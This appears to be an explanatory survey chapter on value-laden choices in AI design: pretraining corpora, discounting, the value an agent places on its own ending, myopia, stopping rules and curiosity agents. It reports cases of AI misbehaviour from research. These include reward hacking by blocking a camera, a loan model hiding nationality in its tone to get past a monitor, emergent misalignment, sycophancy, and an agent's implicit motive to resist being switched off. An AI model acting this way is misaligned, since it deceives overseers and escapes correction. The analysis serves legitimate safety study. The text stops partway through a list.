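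The advantage of good examples throughout pretraining shrank from 36 points to a still large 22, and the advantage of filtering shrank from 14 points to 4. After post-training, a model that had seen bad examples late in pretraining was about 10 points worse than the ordinary model, but one that had seen them throughout was 8 points better. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, the content of a corpus doesn't by itself determine whether it will make the finished model better or worse.

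The effect of the good examples also lasted through another 730 million tokens of training on programming and multiple-choice questions. But the examples gave no protection against training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, which made all the models misaligned on unrelated subjects. No version was consistently more resistant. Post-training also removed most of the differences in traits such as narcissism.

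This post-training wasn't a very hard test. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking, and it didn't include the reinforcement learning that major developers now use. OLMo 3, a model of similar size whose post-training recipe the researchers had partly copied, gave misaligned answers 15% of the time without any of their extra documents, close to the 13% of their best model in the table. OLMo 3 differs in many other ways, but its score suggests that developers can get a similar result by other means.

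Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found much less persistence in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more concerned about animals by training one copy on about 2,500 reports and policy papers they had generated, in which attention to animal welfare leads to good results, and another copy on questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both copies on 26 questions about subjects such as farming and wildlife, and another AI graded the answers.

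The copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of ordinary chatbot training unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 examples they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper lists an effect that survives later fine-tuning among its contributions, but in these results the advantage of training on documents disappeared. In a separate comparison, some concern carried over to humans, whom the documents never mentioned, and this effect persisted after some further training.

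Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that in this comparison they added their documents to a model that had already been through chatbot training, while Tice and colleagues began with one that hadn't. The animal documents also came to only about 5 million tokens, while the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* came to about 5.5 billion, roughly a thousand times as many. The comparison between documents and questions is also uneven, because the first copy learned from 27 times as many relevant tokens as the second.

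Another of their results concerns which model writes the training documents, a choice that might look purely technical. With the same templates, documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast and 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each figure comes from one training run, so the gap may partly be luck. Still, a developer who picks the cheapest model to write training data could be changing the values of the model trained on it.

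### Two defences of neutrality

Developers don't invent most of the opinions in a pretraining corpus, so there is some truth in the defence that pretraining is neutral because the data are simply what people wrote. Some of developers' choices also have little to do with values. For example, C4's filters removed "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, which doesn't seem to have disadvantaged anyone.

Some people write more than others, and crawlers find some people's writing more easily. In an open copy of the Reddit-based corpus used for GPT-2, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. When that corpus was new, most Reddit users were young men. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) argues that data collected from social systems in this way always overrepresent a few popular subjects and sources. It also proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, testing a model on more of the same data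 can't show how well it does on most other subjects and sources. A high test score therefore doesn't prove that the model works well for people who rarely appear in the data.

People did not write all the text used in pretraining. The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent site, which uses machine translation for many foreign patents. Even with a complete archive of human writing, developers would have to choose a unit to count. Counting by word gives a prolific blogger thousands of times as much influence as someone who has written one letter.

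The other defence is that post-training decides the values anyway. This is partly right about personality traits and concern for animals, where later training removed most or all of the measured effect. On present evidence, it is wrong about answers to dilemmas over deception and power, at least for small models with ordinary post-training. Christian and colleagues' reward models also kept traits of the base models they were built on. Gaps in technical knowledge were the most persistent, remaining after determined attempts to fill them, although O'Brien and colleagues didn't test the effect of full chatbot training. The question is largely open for dialect, region and social class, because the audits of web filters measured whose text developers removed, and few of them involved training models to test the effect.

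This second defence also implies that the values have to come from somewhere, and only moves the decision to a later stage. It doesn't work for a goal-neutral design that stops at pretraining, such as a language model used purely as a predictor, because there is no later stage in which anyone could correct the choice of text.

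## Time horizons, discounting and the value of an ending

The loss function, the prior and the data shape what a system learns. An agent also needs a horizon, and designers usually set it with a *discount function*, which gives each future reward a weight that depends on when it arrives. The agent then maximises the weighted total

*V* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *w*ₜ its weight. A finite horizon of *m* steps gives the first *m* rewards a weight of 1 and all later ones a weight of 0. Geometric discounting, the most common kind, multiplies the weight by the same factor γ at every step, so a reward *t* steps away has weight γ^*t*.

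Small differences in the discount factor γ greatly change how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its weight if γ is 0.99 and 61% if γ is 0.999. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a larger one in 500 steps. If γ is 0.99, it waits only if the later reward is more than 152 times as large, while 1.65 times is enough if γ is 0.999.

The discount factor also means little until someone sets the length of a step. At 0.99, half of the total weight falls on the first 69 steps. If engineers upgrade a robot from acting once a minute to acting once a second but leave the factor unchanged, half of the weight falls on the next 69 seconds instead of the next 69 minutes.

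### When a horizon is only a convenience

Without discounting, an agent that runs forever may expect an infinite total reward from every policy, so it can't tell which policy is better. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this as a main reason for discounting. This technical reason can't justify choosing a discount factor of 0.99 over 0.999, because any factor below 1 solves the problem.

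One philosophical justification for geometric discounting is that it suits an agent that has a fixed chance of 1 − γ of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to an average life of 100 steps, which engineers could check against how often the machine fails. But not caring what happens afterwards is a value judgment. Even if a program that manages a town's reservoir is likely to break down within 100 days, the town will still need water on day 101.

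Researchers often fix a finite lifetime just to keep the mathematics simple. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) does so, with the remark that the agent is presumably retired at the end. This is harmless in a proof, and some horizons are harmless in practice too. A player of 20 Questions plays the same way with a horizon of 20 questions or 2,000. Similarly, a programmer who sets the discount factor γ to 0.99 makes a value judgment, but can then stop planning after 500 steps just to save computing time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after that changes a policy's value by at most 0.7% of the maximum.

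One technical requirement, time consistency, narrows the choice of discount function. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather take $100 today than $110 tomorrow. A discount function that makes an agent change its plans like this is *time-inconsistent*. Lattimore and Hutter describe such an agent, which can collect a single payment worth 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on. It always considers only the current step and the next. On the first step it decides to wait for the 2/3, and on the second it decides to wait for the 3/4. It repeats this at every step, so it waits forever and earns nothing.

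An agent that discounts geometrically does collect the payment. With a discount factor of 0.9 it takes 3/4 on the third step, and with 0.999 it waits until the 31st step and takes 31/32. A fixed lifetime is also consistent, but the designer has to know the lifetime in advance. Among rules that depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting is consistent. Requiring consistency therefore determines the shape of the discount function, but the designer still has to choose the factor.

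Lattimore and Hutter describe how to avoid discounting by building any preference for early or late rewards into the rewards themselves, which must then shrink fast enough to keep their total finite. Whoever defines the rewards still has to make the same judgment about the future that choosing a discount would require.

### What an ending is worth

A horizon is the time after which outcomes no longer matter to the agent. Designers also need to specify how much the agent values ceasing to exist before then. In AIXI, this follows from the formula for value, without anyone having decided it.

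Some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing observations. Such a program might give one observation a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, leaving 0.1 for no observation. Hutter couldn't simply exclude these programs, because no algorithm can identify all of them. The value formula multiplies each reward by its probability and adds the results, so the missing 0.1 contributes zero.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that an agent maximising this value behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step, although that 0 appears nowhere in its design.

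Whether death's value of 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. If an agent would earn 0.8 at every step by continuing, and the weights on those steps total 1, continuing is worth 0.8 and dying is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes continuing worth −0.2 but leaves dying at 0, so the agent seeks death. Martin and colleagues prove that a version of AIXI that already knows how its environment works avoids certain death when rewards can't be negative and seeks it when they are all negative.

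If rewards never stop, subtracting 1 from each of them lowers the value of every policy equally and doesn't change their ranking. But when an agent can die, the rewards after death stay at 0 while all the others fall by 1, so the ranking can change. Designers who use a scale from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1 may think they have only changed the units.

The zero assigned to whatever follows an ending also matters in ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a simulated grid where an agent gains 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The game is supposed to end when the block goes in. They added the penalty to make the agent finish quickly, which works because the penalties stop when the game ends. If the agent gained 0.01 per step instead, it could increase its total reward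 by delaying the last push.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can't learn this from its own death. Suppose it starts with even odds on two hypotheses that are identical except that one includes a 10% chance of death at each step. After it survives 20 steps, the odds on the dangerous hypothesis are 0.9^20, or about 0.12 to 1. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

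They suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, because an agent that wanted to end itself would do so once it became capable enough, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous and would need a reasonably safe way to end itself.

### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a small environment in which the value of an ending decides what the agent does. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before it pays. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth

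1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An agent that always takes the risk has a (1/2)^*t* chance of still being there to collect the reward at step *t*, and that reward is also weighted by (1/2)^*t*. The value of always taking the risk is the sum of 2 × (1/4)^*t* over all steps, which is 2/3, so the safe policy has a higher value.

This calculation values every step after the ending at 0. Suppose we value each of them at *d*. The chance that the risky agent's run has ended by step *t* is 1 − (1/2)^*t*. Weighted and added up, these chances come to 2/3, so the risky policy is worth

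2/3 + 2*d*/3

and it wins once *d* is above 1/2. Nothing in the environment determines *d*. If somebody replaces a broken delivery robot the same day, its designers might reasonably set *d* close to 1, because the parcels still arrive. If nobody would replace it, 0 may be right. Subtracting 3 from both rewards while leaving the ending at 0 has the same effect on the choice as setting *d* to 3.

Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. A program that stops producing observations may just be a hypothesis that has run out of predictions, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to happen when the agent is about to die. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, so that the agent considers every way of dividing it among the possible futures and judges each policy by the division under which that policy does worst.

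This favours the risky policy in the example, even though it sounds cautious. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst future the agent can represent still gives a reward of 1 at every step. That amounts to setting *d* to 1. If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, even though the environment never gives that reward, the worst future gives 0 at every step and the safe policy is favoured again.

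| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 per step | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, worth 1/2 per step | 1 | 1 |
| Ignorance, worst case, rewards of 1 or 2 possible | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case, reward of 0 also possible | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignored, with the other probabilities rescaled to total 1 | 1 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and that rescaling might have a better philosophical basis. Until somebody settles this, a designer who uses the standard formula is choosing the first row of the table.

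### What next-word training rewards across time

A predictor that learns from a fixed archive has no rewards to discount and no ending to value, but its training still has a time horizon. Researchers call a short-sighted system *myopic*, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three things this could mean for a language model.

It could mean that the model never considers the future. Next-word training doesn't produce this, because considering the future often helps to predict the next word. To predict the next move in a chess game, for example, it helps to work out how the opponent will reply.

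It could also mean that the model's computation at each word serves only to predict the next one, which isn't true of ordinary training either. Later predictions can use intermediate results from earlier ones, so training also adjusts the computation at each word to reduce later errors. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is". If its capacity is limited, it may give up a little accuracy on an easy word to prepare for a hard one.

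*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured how much this preparation matters. It compared normally trained models with "myopic" ones, trained with a method that blocks the influence of later errors on earlier computation. In an artificial task, the models read a list of numbers and occasionally had to add up the sines of the last ten, which was too much to compute at once. Normal models learned to work out each sine in advance, even when fewer than one in ten would be needed. In that version, the normal models' error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. With real text, the gap was small for models the size of GPT-2, apparently because most of what a small model computes for the next word is useful later anyway. At 2.8 billion parameters, the gap was no longer negligible.

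The third meaning matters most for safety. It is essentially what Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the model for its effects on the world. Next-word training on a fixed archive has this property, because after each prediction the model receives the real next word, whatever it predicted. When the model is used, it reads its own output instead. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, argue that people often conflate these two phases and should distinguish them.

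A model trained in this way can still copy the preferences of the people it predicts, and further training can remove its myopia. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that developers now use reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning. Each word then influences the words after it, and the reward depends on the result of the reasoning.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

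Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to earn reward in ways its designers would reject, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Some of these methods take several steps, and the early steps lead to reward only later. If training never credits earlier actions with later rewards, the agent has no incentive to learn these multi-step methods.

The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, called MONA, relies on this. Ordinary training adjusts each action to increase its immediate reward plus all the discounted rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

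immediate reward + overseer's approval

The agent's discount factor is effectively zero. It can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the value of each step.

In one experiment, a language model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that never triggered the monitor but described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then used the tone to decide. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

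In the simulated grid, an agent is rewarded for pushing a block into a hole, and the game ends when a camera sees the block go in. The agent can obstruct the camera with one block and then collect the reward twice. When the approval is good, an agent with a horizon of one step pushes in a single block as intended, while agents with long horizons learn to obstruct the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, agents with very short horizons failed at the task, but some intermediate horizon still gave good results without cheating. To find that horizon, somebody has to know which behaviour counts as cheating.

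A short horizon leaves the judgment about the future to the overseer. If the overseer's approval depends on real outcomes, the long horizon comes back. In another version of the loan experiment, approval came from letting a separate, frozen model finish each case and checking the result. The trained model soon learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

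MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering a user. It rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand, probably including AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between excellence and evidence of safety, and in early 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for existing systems.

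### How selection lengthens a horizon

Setting the discount factor to zero makes an agent short-sighted only if nothing else in its development optimizes over a longer period. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a game that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step and one that always defects averages −1/2, but an agent that counts only the present reward should defect every time.

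Simple learners with a discount factor of zero almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many of the resulting agents cooperated, especially in large populations. Agents that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their earlier cooperation when the outer loop compared scores, so the loop copied them. Each learner still valued only immediate reward, and the researchers hadn't changed the rewards.

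The same thing happened with a predictor that had to predict two random numbers averaging zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became less variable on the next step, and so easier to predict. Doing this immediately added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error. Learners trained in the normal way predicted zero, while the outer loop often favoured learners that made the higher prediction despite the added error.

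Even without an outer loop, a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore future rewards. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the last step, so its records show cooperation alongside good rewards, and it wrongly attributes the benefit of the earlier action to the present one.

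One proposed remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most of the game's settings. It didn't work in a simulated news service, where population-based training had produced recommenders that became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests more.

MONA could fail in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues report that models trained with it try multi-step tricks, although the training doesn't reinforce them. A developer who trained 20 such models and released the one with the best final score could select a model that had kept one of these tricks. Consequence invariance would rule this out, since it also covers the choice among saved models.

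How selection affects the time horizon depends on where the scores come from. Choosing the model that best predicts archived text doesn't lengthen the horizon, because no candidate could have influenced the archive. But if a company tries several versions on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the best results after a month, the selection has a one-month horizon, even if each version was trained only to predict the next click.

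## Stopping rules for evidence, exploration, training and deliberation

A *stopping rule* is the condition that ends a process such as collecting data, exploring, training or deliberating. A company that picks a model after a month of user tests has also decided that a month is long enough. Continuing usually has some benefit, such as fewer errors, but it requires giving up time, money or reward. The people who would give these up are often not the people harmed if the process stops too soon.

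### How much evidence is enough

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that doesn't fix the number of observations in advance. Suppose researchers have to decide whether a drug leaves the recovery rate at 50% or raises it to 70%. After each patient, they calculate the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the results so far if the rate is 70% divided by their probability if it is 50%. Each recovery multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The researchers stop and approve the drug if the ratio reaches an upper boundary *A*, or stop and reject it if the ratio reaches a lower boundary *B*.

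Let α be the chance of approving a useless drug that the researchers will tolerate, and β the chance of rejecting a good one. The boundaries are then approximately

*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α)

Any results that end the trial at *A* are at least *A* times as probable with a good drug as with a useless one. A trial of a good drug ends at *A* with probability 1 − β, so a trial of a useless one does so with probability at most (1 − β)/*A*. Setting this bound equal to α gives the formula *A* = (1 − β)/α.

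With α at 5% and β at 1%, the boundaries are 19.8 and 0.0105. Approval would take nine recoveries in a row, and rejection would take nine failures in a row. If the researchers swap the two error rates, the boundaries become 95 and 0.0505. Approval then takes 14 recoveries in a row, but rejection takes only six failures in a row.

The data don't determine these error rates. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, lets investigators choose which risks of a wrong decision to accept. Lower risks require longer trials. By Wald's approximations, the first version of this trial needs about 48 patients on average if the drug is useless and 35 if it works. Making both errors ten times rarer raises these averages to about 78 and 64. In the longer trial, more patients receive the drug if it is useless, and everyone else waits longer for it if it works.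 Stopping sooner moves the risk to future patients, who may take a useless drug or never be offered a good one.

### Whether the stopping rule changes what the data show

Statisticians disagree about whether the reason for stopping an experiment matters once the data have been collected. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, gives an example with fruit flies. Two biologists each catch 12 flies, nine with white eyes and three with red, and test whether the two colours are equally common. One had planned to catch 12 flies, and the other to stop after catching the third red-eyed fly. If the colours are equally common, the probability of catching at least nine white-eyed flies is 0.07 under the first plan and 0.03 under the second. By the customary 5% standard, only the second biologist has a significant result, although both have the same data.

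Bayesians think the plan should make no difference. If a fraction θ of the flies have white eyes, the probability of these data is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The numbers 220 and 55 count the orders in which the flies could have arrived. They cancel when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to total 1, so if both biologists start with the same prior, they end up with the same posterior. The same is true of any plan in which the decision to stop depends only on the data already seen.

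Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it leads to errors, reply that ignoring the plan makes it easy to manufacture a result. Mayo (2025) explains in *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* that a researcher who keeps sampling until the result is significant will eventually reject a true hypothesis. Even checking after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Frequentists can still check repeatedly, but they have to account for the number of checks.

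Bayesians have some protection too. If an exact hypothesis, such as "half the flies have white eyes", is true, a Bayesian who starts at even odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching odds of 20 to 1 against it, however long the sampling continues. But de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show that this protection doesn't cover every kind of hypothesis, and that the Bayesian argument works fully only for people who believe their priors. Many researchers use a default prior instead. One popular default for a coin that may be biased treats it as ten times more probable that the coin lands the same way at least 99% of the time than that its chance of heads is between 49% and 51%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would bet accordingly, and most said no.

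In *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, Gandenberger (2017) separates what to believe from what to do. Mammona, a scientist who owns shares in a drug company, stops a trial as soon as the results look good enough or 1,000 patients have taken part. Charis, who wants approval only for a drug that works, treats a number of patients fixed in advance. If they report the same data, a Bayesian regulator should draw the same conclusion about the drug from either trial. But companies learn what the regulator accepts, and if it ignores stopping rules, more of them will run trials like Mammona's. Gandenberger proves that the regulator can therefore be right to demand stronger evidence from such trials, or even to refuse them. The right policy depends partly on how much the regulator values keeping out a useless drug compared with approving a good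 one.

This compromise is convincing, and it also applies to AI predictors. If the people who supply a predictor's data have a stake in its forecasts, its developers have reason to care about when those people stop collecting data.

### When to stop exploring

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes BayesExp, the agent that adds bursts of exploration to reward-seeking. The agent calculates how much information it would expect to gain if it did nothing but explore. If that amount is above a threshold ε, it starts a burst, and otherwise it seeks reward. The same ε determines how long a burst lasts, because the agent explores until only a fraction ε of the total discount weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.99, a threshold of 0.1 gives bursts of 230 steps, and 0.01 gives bursts of 459. A lower threshold therefore makes exploration both more frequent and longer.

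The threshold determines how much reward the agent will risk for a bit of information. Suppose a cleaning robot can run one test to settle whether a product is safe. The test gains 0.47 bits on average if the robot is already 90% sure that the product is safe, and 0.08 bits if it is 99% sure. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot would run the test in the first case but not in the second, unless its rewards gave it another reason to. It would treat a 1% chance that the product is poisonous just like a 1% chance that it leaves streaks, because bits measure uncertainty, not harm. Skipping the test saves the owner money but leaves everyone in the house at risk of poisoning.

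The paper's experiments tested the two kinds of behaviour that BayesExp switches between, though not BayesExp itself. The agents moved through small mazes where each step on an empty tile brought a penalty of 1 and each step on a dispenser had a 75% chance of a reward of 100. A reward-seeking agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one larger maze, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one. A curiosity agent found a dispenser, ignored it and went on to discover more than 90% of the maze. Any threshold between these extremes trades some reward for some knowledge of the maze. In the earlier example of the bank that never lent to one district, the bank's failure to explore harmed the applicants.

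### Early stopping as a prior

*Gradient descent* trains a model by repeatedly changing its weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Developers often stop before the loss on the training data reaches its minimum, because a model that fits that data too closely also fits its random noise.

In linear regression, we can calculate exactly what stopping early does. Suppose a model predicts how much a drug lowers blood pressure, with one weight for patients in group A and another for patients in group B. Both weights start at zero and change in very small steps. After training for a time *t*, each weight is

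β(*t*) = β̂ (1 − e^(−*st*))

Here β̂ is the weight that fits the data best, and *s* is the group's share of the patients. Suppose 99% of patients are in group A, 1% are in group B, and the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in both. At *t* = 10, the model predicts a drop of 10 points for group A but less than 1 point for group B. The average squared error has fallen by more than 99%, so a developer who watches only the average could easily stop there. The predicted drop for group B doesn't reach 9.5 points until *t* = 300.

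Another way to keep weights small is *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of λβ² for each weight to the average squared error. The best weight is then β̂ × *s*/(*s* + λ). With λ = 0.1, the model predicts 9.1 points for group A and 0.9 for group B, close to the result of stopping at *t* = 10. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that setting λ = 1/*t* gives comparable results throughout training. The expected squared error in the weights after early stopping is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

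They also prove that stopping early gives exactly the same weights as a slightly different kind of penalty. In this example, the penalty on each weight is *s*/(e^(*st*) − 1). At *t* = 10, this is about 0.00005 for group A and 0.095 for group B. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the equivalence to training whose step size changes over time.

A ridge penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, meaning an initial belief that each weight is probably small. With *n* patients, random noise of variance σ² and a prior of variance τ², the matching penalty is σ²/(*n*τ²). Training for twice as long therefore corresponds roughly to doubling the variance of the prior. If group B has few patients and the measurements are noisy, this prior may make the model more accurate, but it pulls the prediction for group B towards no effect. Starting group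 B's weight at the value for group A would instead pull the prediction towards the effect in group A, which may be more plausible. Either way, patients in the smaller group suffer most of the harm from stopping too soon.

### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, developers save versions of the model, called *checkpoints*, and usually release only one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. On mathematics, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out answers was about 0.7 points less accurate than the last one. Picking by accuracy on held-out questions avoided this drop, but didn't clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. The two measures therefore favour different models, although the difference here was small.

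The choice of checkpoint can have a larger effect on how a model behaves outside its task. Training on bad medical advice made Tice and colleagues' models misaligned on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models to write insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. They asked both to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". For DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, the copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

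The misalignment usually appeared after the models had learned most of the task. In one run of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8, when its answers were not yet significantly worse than those of the copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the skill and no significant misalignment. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their runs. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models to give reckless medical advice, no checkpoint had 90% of the skill and still behaved well. A checkpoint with no significant misalignment may still be unsafe, because each test used only 720 completions, which another AI graded.

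Which checkpoint looks safe also depends on the benchmark. In one training run of Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 12, when the model had learned 75% of the task. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the last acceptable checkpoint was at step 36, when the model had learned the whole task. A developer who used only TruthfulQA to choose a checkpoint would therefore have kept a misaligned model.

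A poor choice of checkpoint may be hard to undo. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers largely establishes the values a model expresses, and that later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changes them.

Commercial releases can go wrong in a similar way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was too sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear, and soon withdrew it. OpenAI explained that its automated evaluations had generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to what it had measured and released the update.

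### When to stop thinking

A trained system may still have to decide how long to think before it acts. In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formalised this as the *value of computation*:

expected value of the best action after the calculation − expected value of the best action now − cost of the calculation

Suppose an ambulance's navigation system has found a route that takes 10 minutes. Another route has a 20% chance of taking 5 minutes and an 80% chance of taking longer than 10. Checking the second route would save an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute of driving, so the system should check it only if checking takes less than a minute. If the second route couldn't take less than 10 minutes, checking it would be worthless, because the result wouldn't change the decision.

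Calculating the exact value of every possible calculation would take too long. Russell and Wefald therefore proposed estimating the value of one calculation at a time, as if the system would act immediately afterwards. A system that does this can stop deliberating too soon when two calculations are useful only together.

Many systems have a fixed budget. The agents in *AIXIjs* plan by simulating possible futures. With very few simulations per move, even an agent with a perfect model of the maze never reached the dispenser. An observer could have concluded that it didn't want the reward. The unit of the budget matters too. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Thompson sampling did much worse than the standard Bayesian agent when both had 600 simulations per move. The gap narrowed when both had 100 milliseconds per move, because Thompson sampling simulates only one hypothesis at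 a time. The second test also let both agents plan further ahead, so the change of unit may not be the only reason the gap narrowed.

Language models that reason in writing before they answer usually have a *token budget*, a maximum length for the reasoning. Suppose that doubling the budget costs two cents per question and raises the share of correct answers from 90% to 92%. The larger budget is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than $1. A company that loses only 20 cents in goodwill for each wrong answer would keep the smaller budget. A user who takes the wrong dose of a medicine because of the answer could lose far more, but wouldn't know that the company had chosen to limit the reasoning to save money.

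## Curiosity agents and what they count as knowledge

Unlike a reward-seeking agent, a knowledge-seeking agent never has to decide when it has explored enough, because exploring is all it does. Laurent Orseau proposed these agents so that an AI wouldn't depend on somebody's choice of rewards. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) complains that AIXI relies on a "teacher" to define its tasks by rewarding some results and not others. In the 2014 journal version, Orseau adds that this arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

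Knowledge is supposed to be less arbitrary than reward. *AIXIjs* calls it an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", where the model class is the agent's set of hypotheses. The designer also has to choose a formula for how much an observation is worth, and the formulas in this literature lead to very different behaviour.

### Why knowledge is hard to fake

An agent that seeks reward may learn to tamper with its reward signal. Ring and Orseau study this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by giving agents a "delusion box", which lets them rewrite their observations before receiving them. A reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it does this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent whose goal is to observe a particular event has the box display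 that event. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly has the box show something predictable, so it no longer observes the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't rely on the box. It already knows what it would tell the box to display, so it would learn nothing from looking. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser 2013), Orseau said that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by deceiving itself.

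Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But they also consider environments that can alter the agent's code, where it tries to protect itself because damage would stop it from choosing its experiments intelligently. It therefore has an implicit preference for its own survival, although its utility function is defined only in terms of knowledge. This gives it a motive to resist being switched off, and avoiding such resistance was one of the main reasons for wanting AI without goals.

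### Surprise and information

Let ξ(*e*) be the probability that the agent gave to an observation *e* before making it, averaged over all its hypotheses. The three standard utilities are:

- Square: −ξ(*e*)
- Shannon: −log₂ ξ(*e*)
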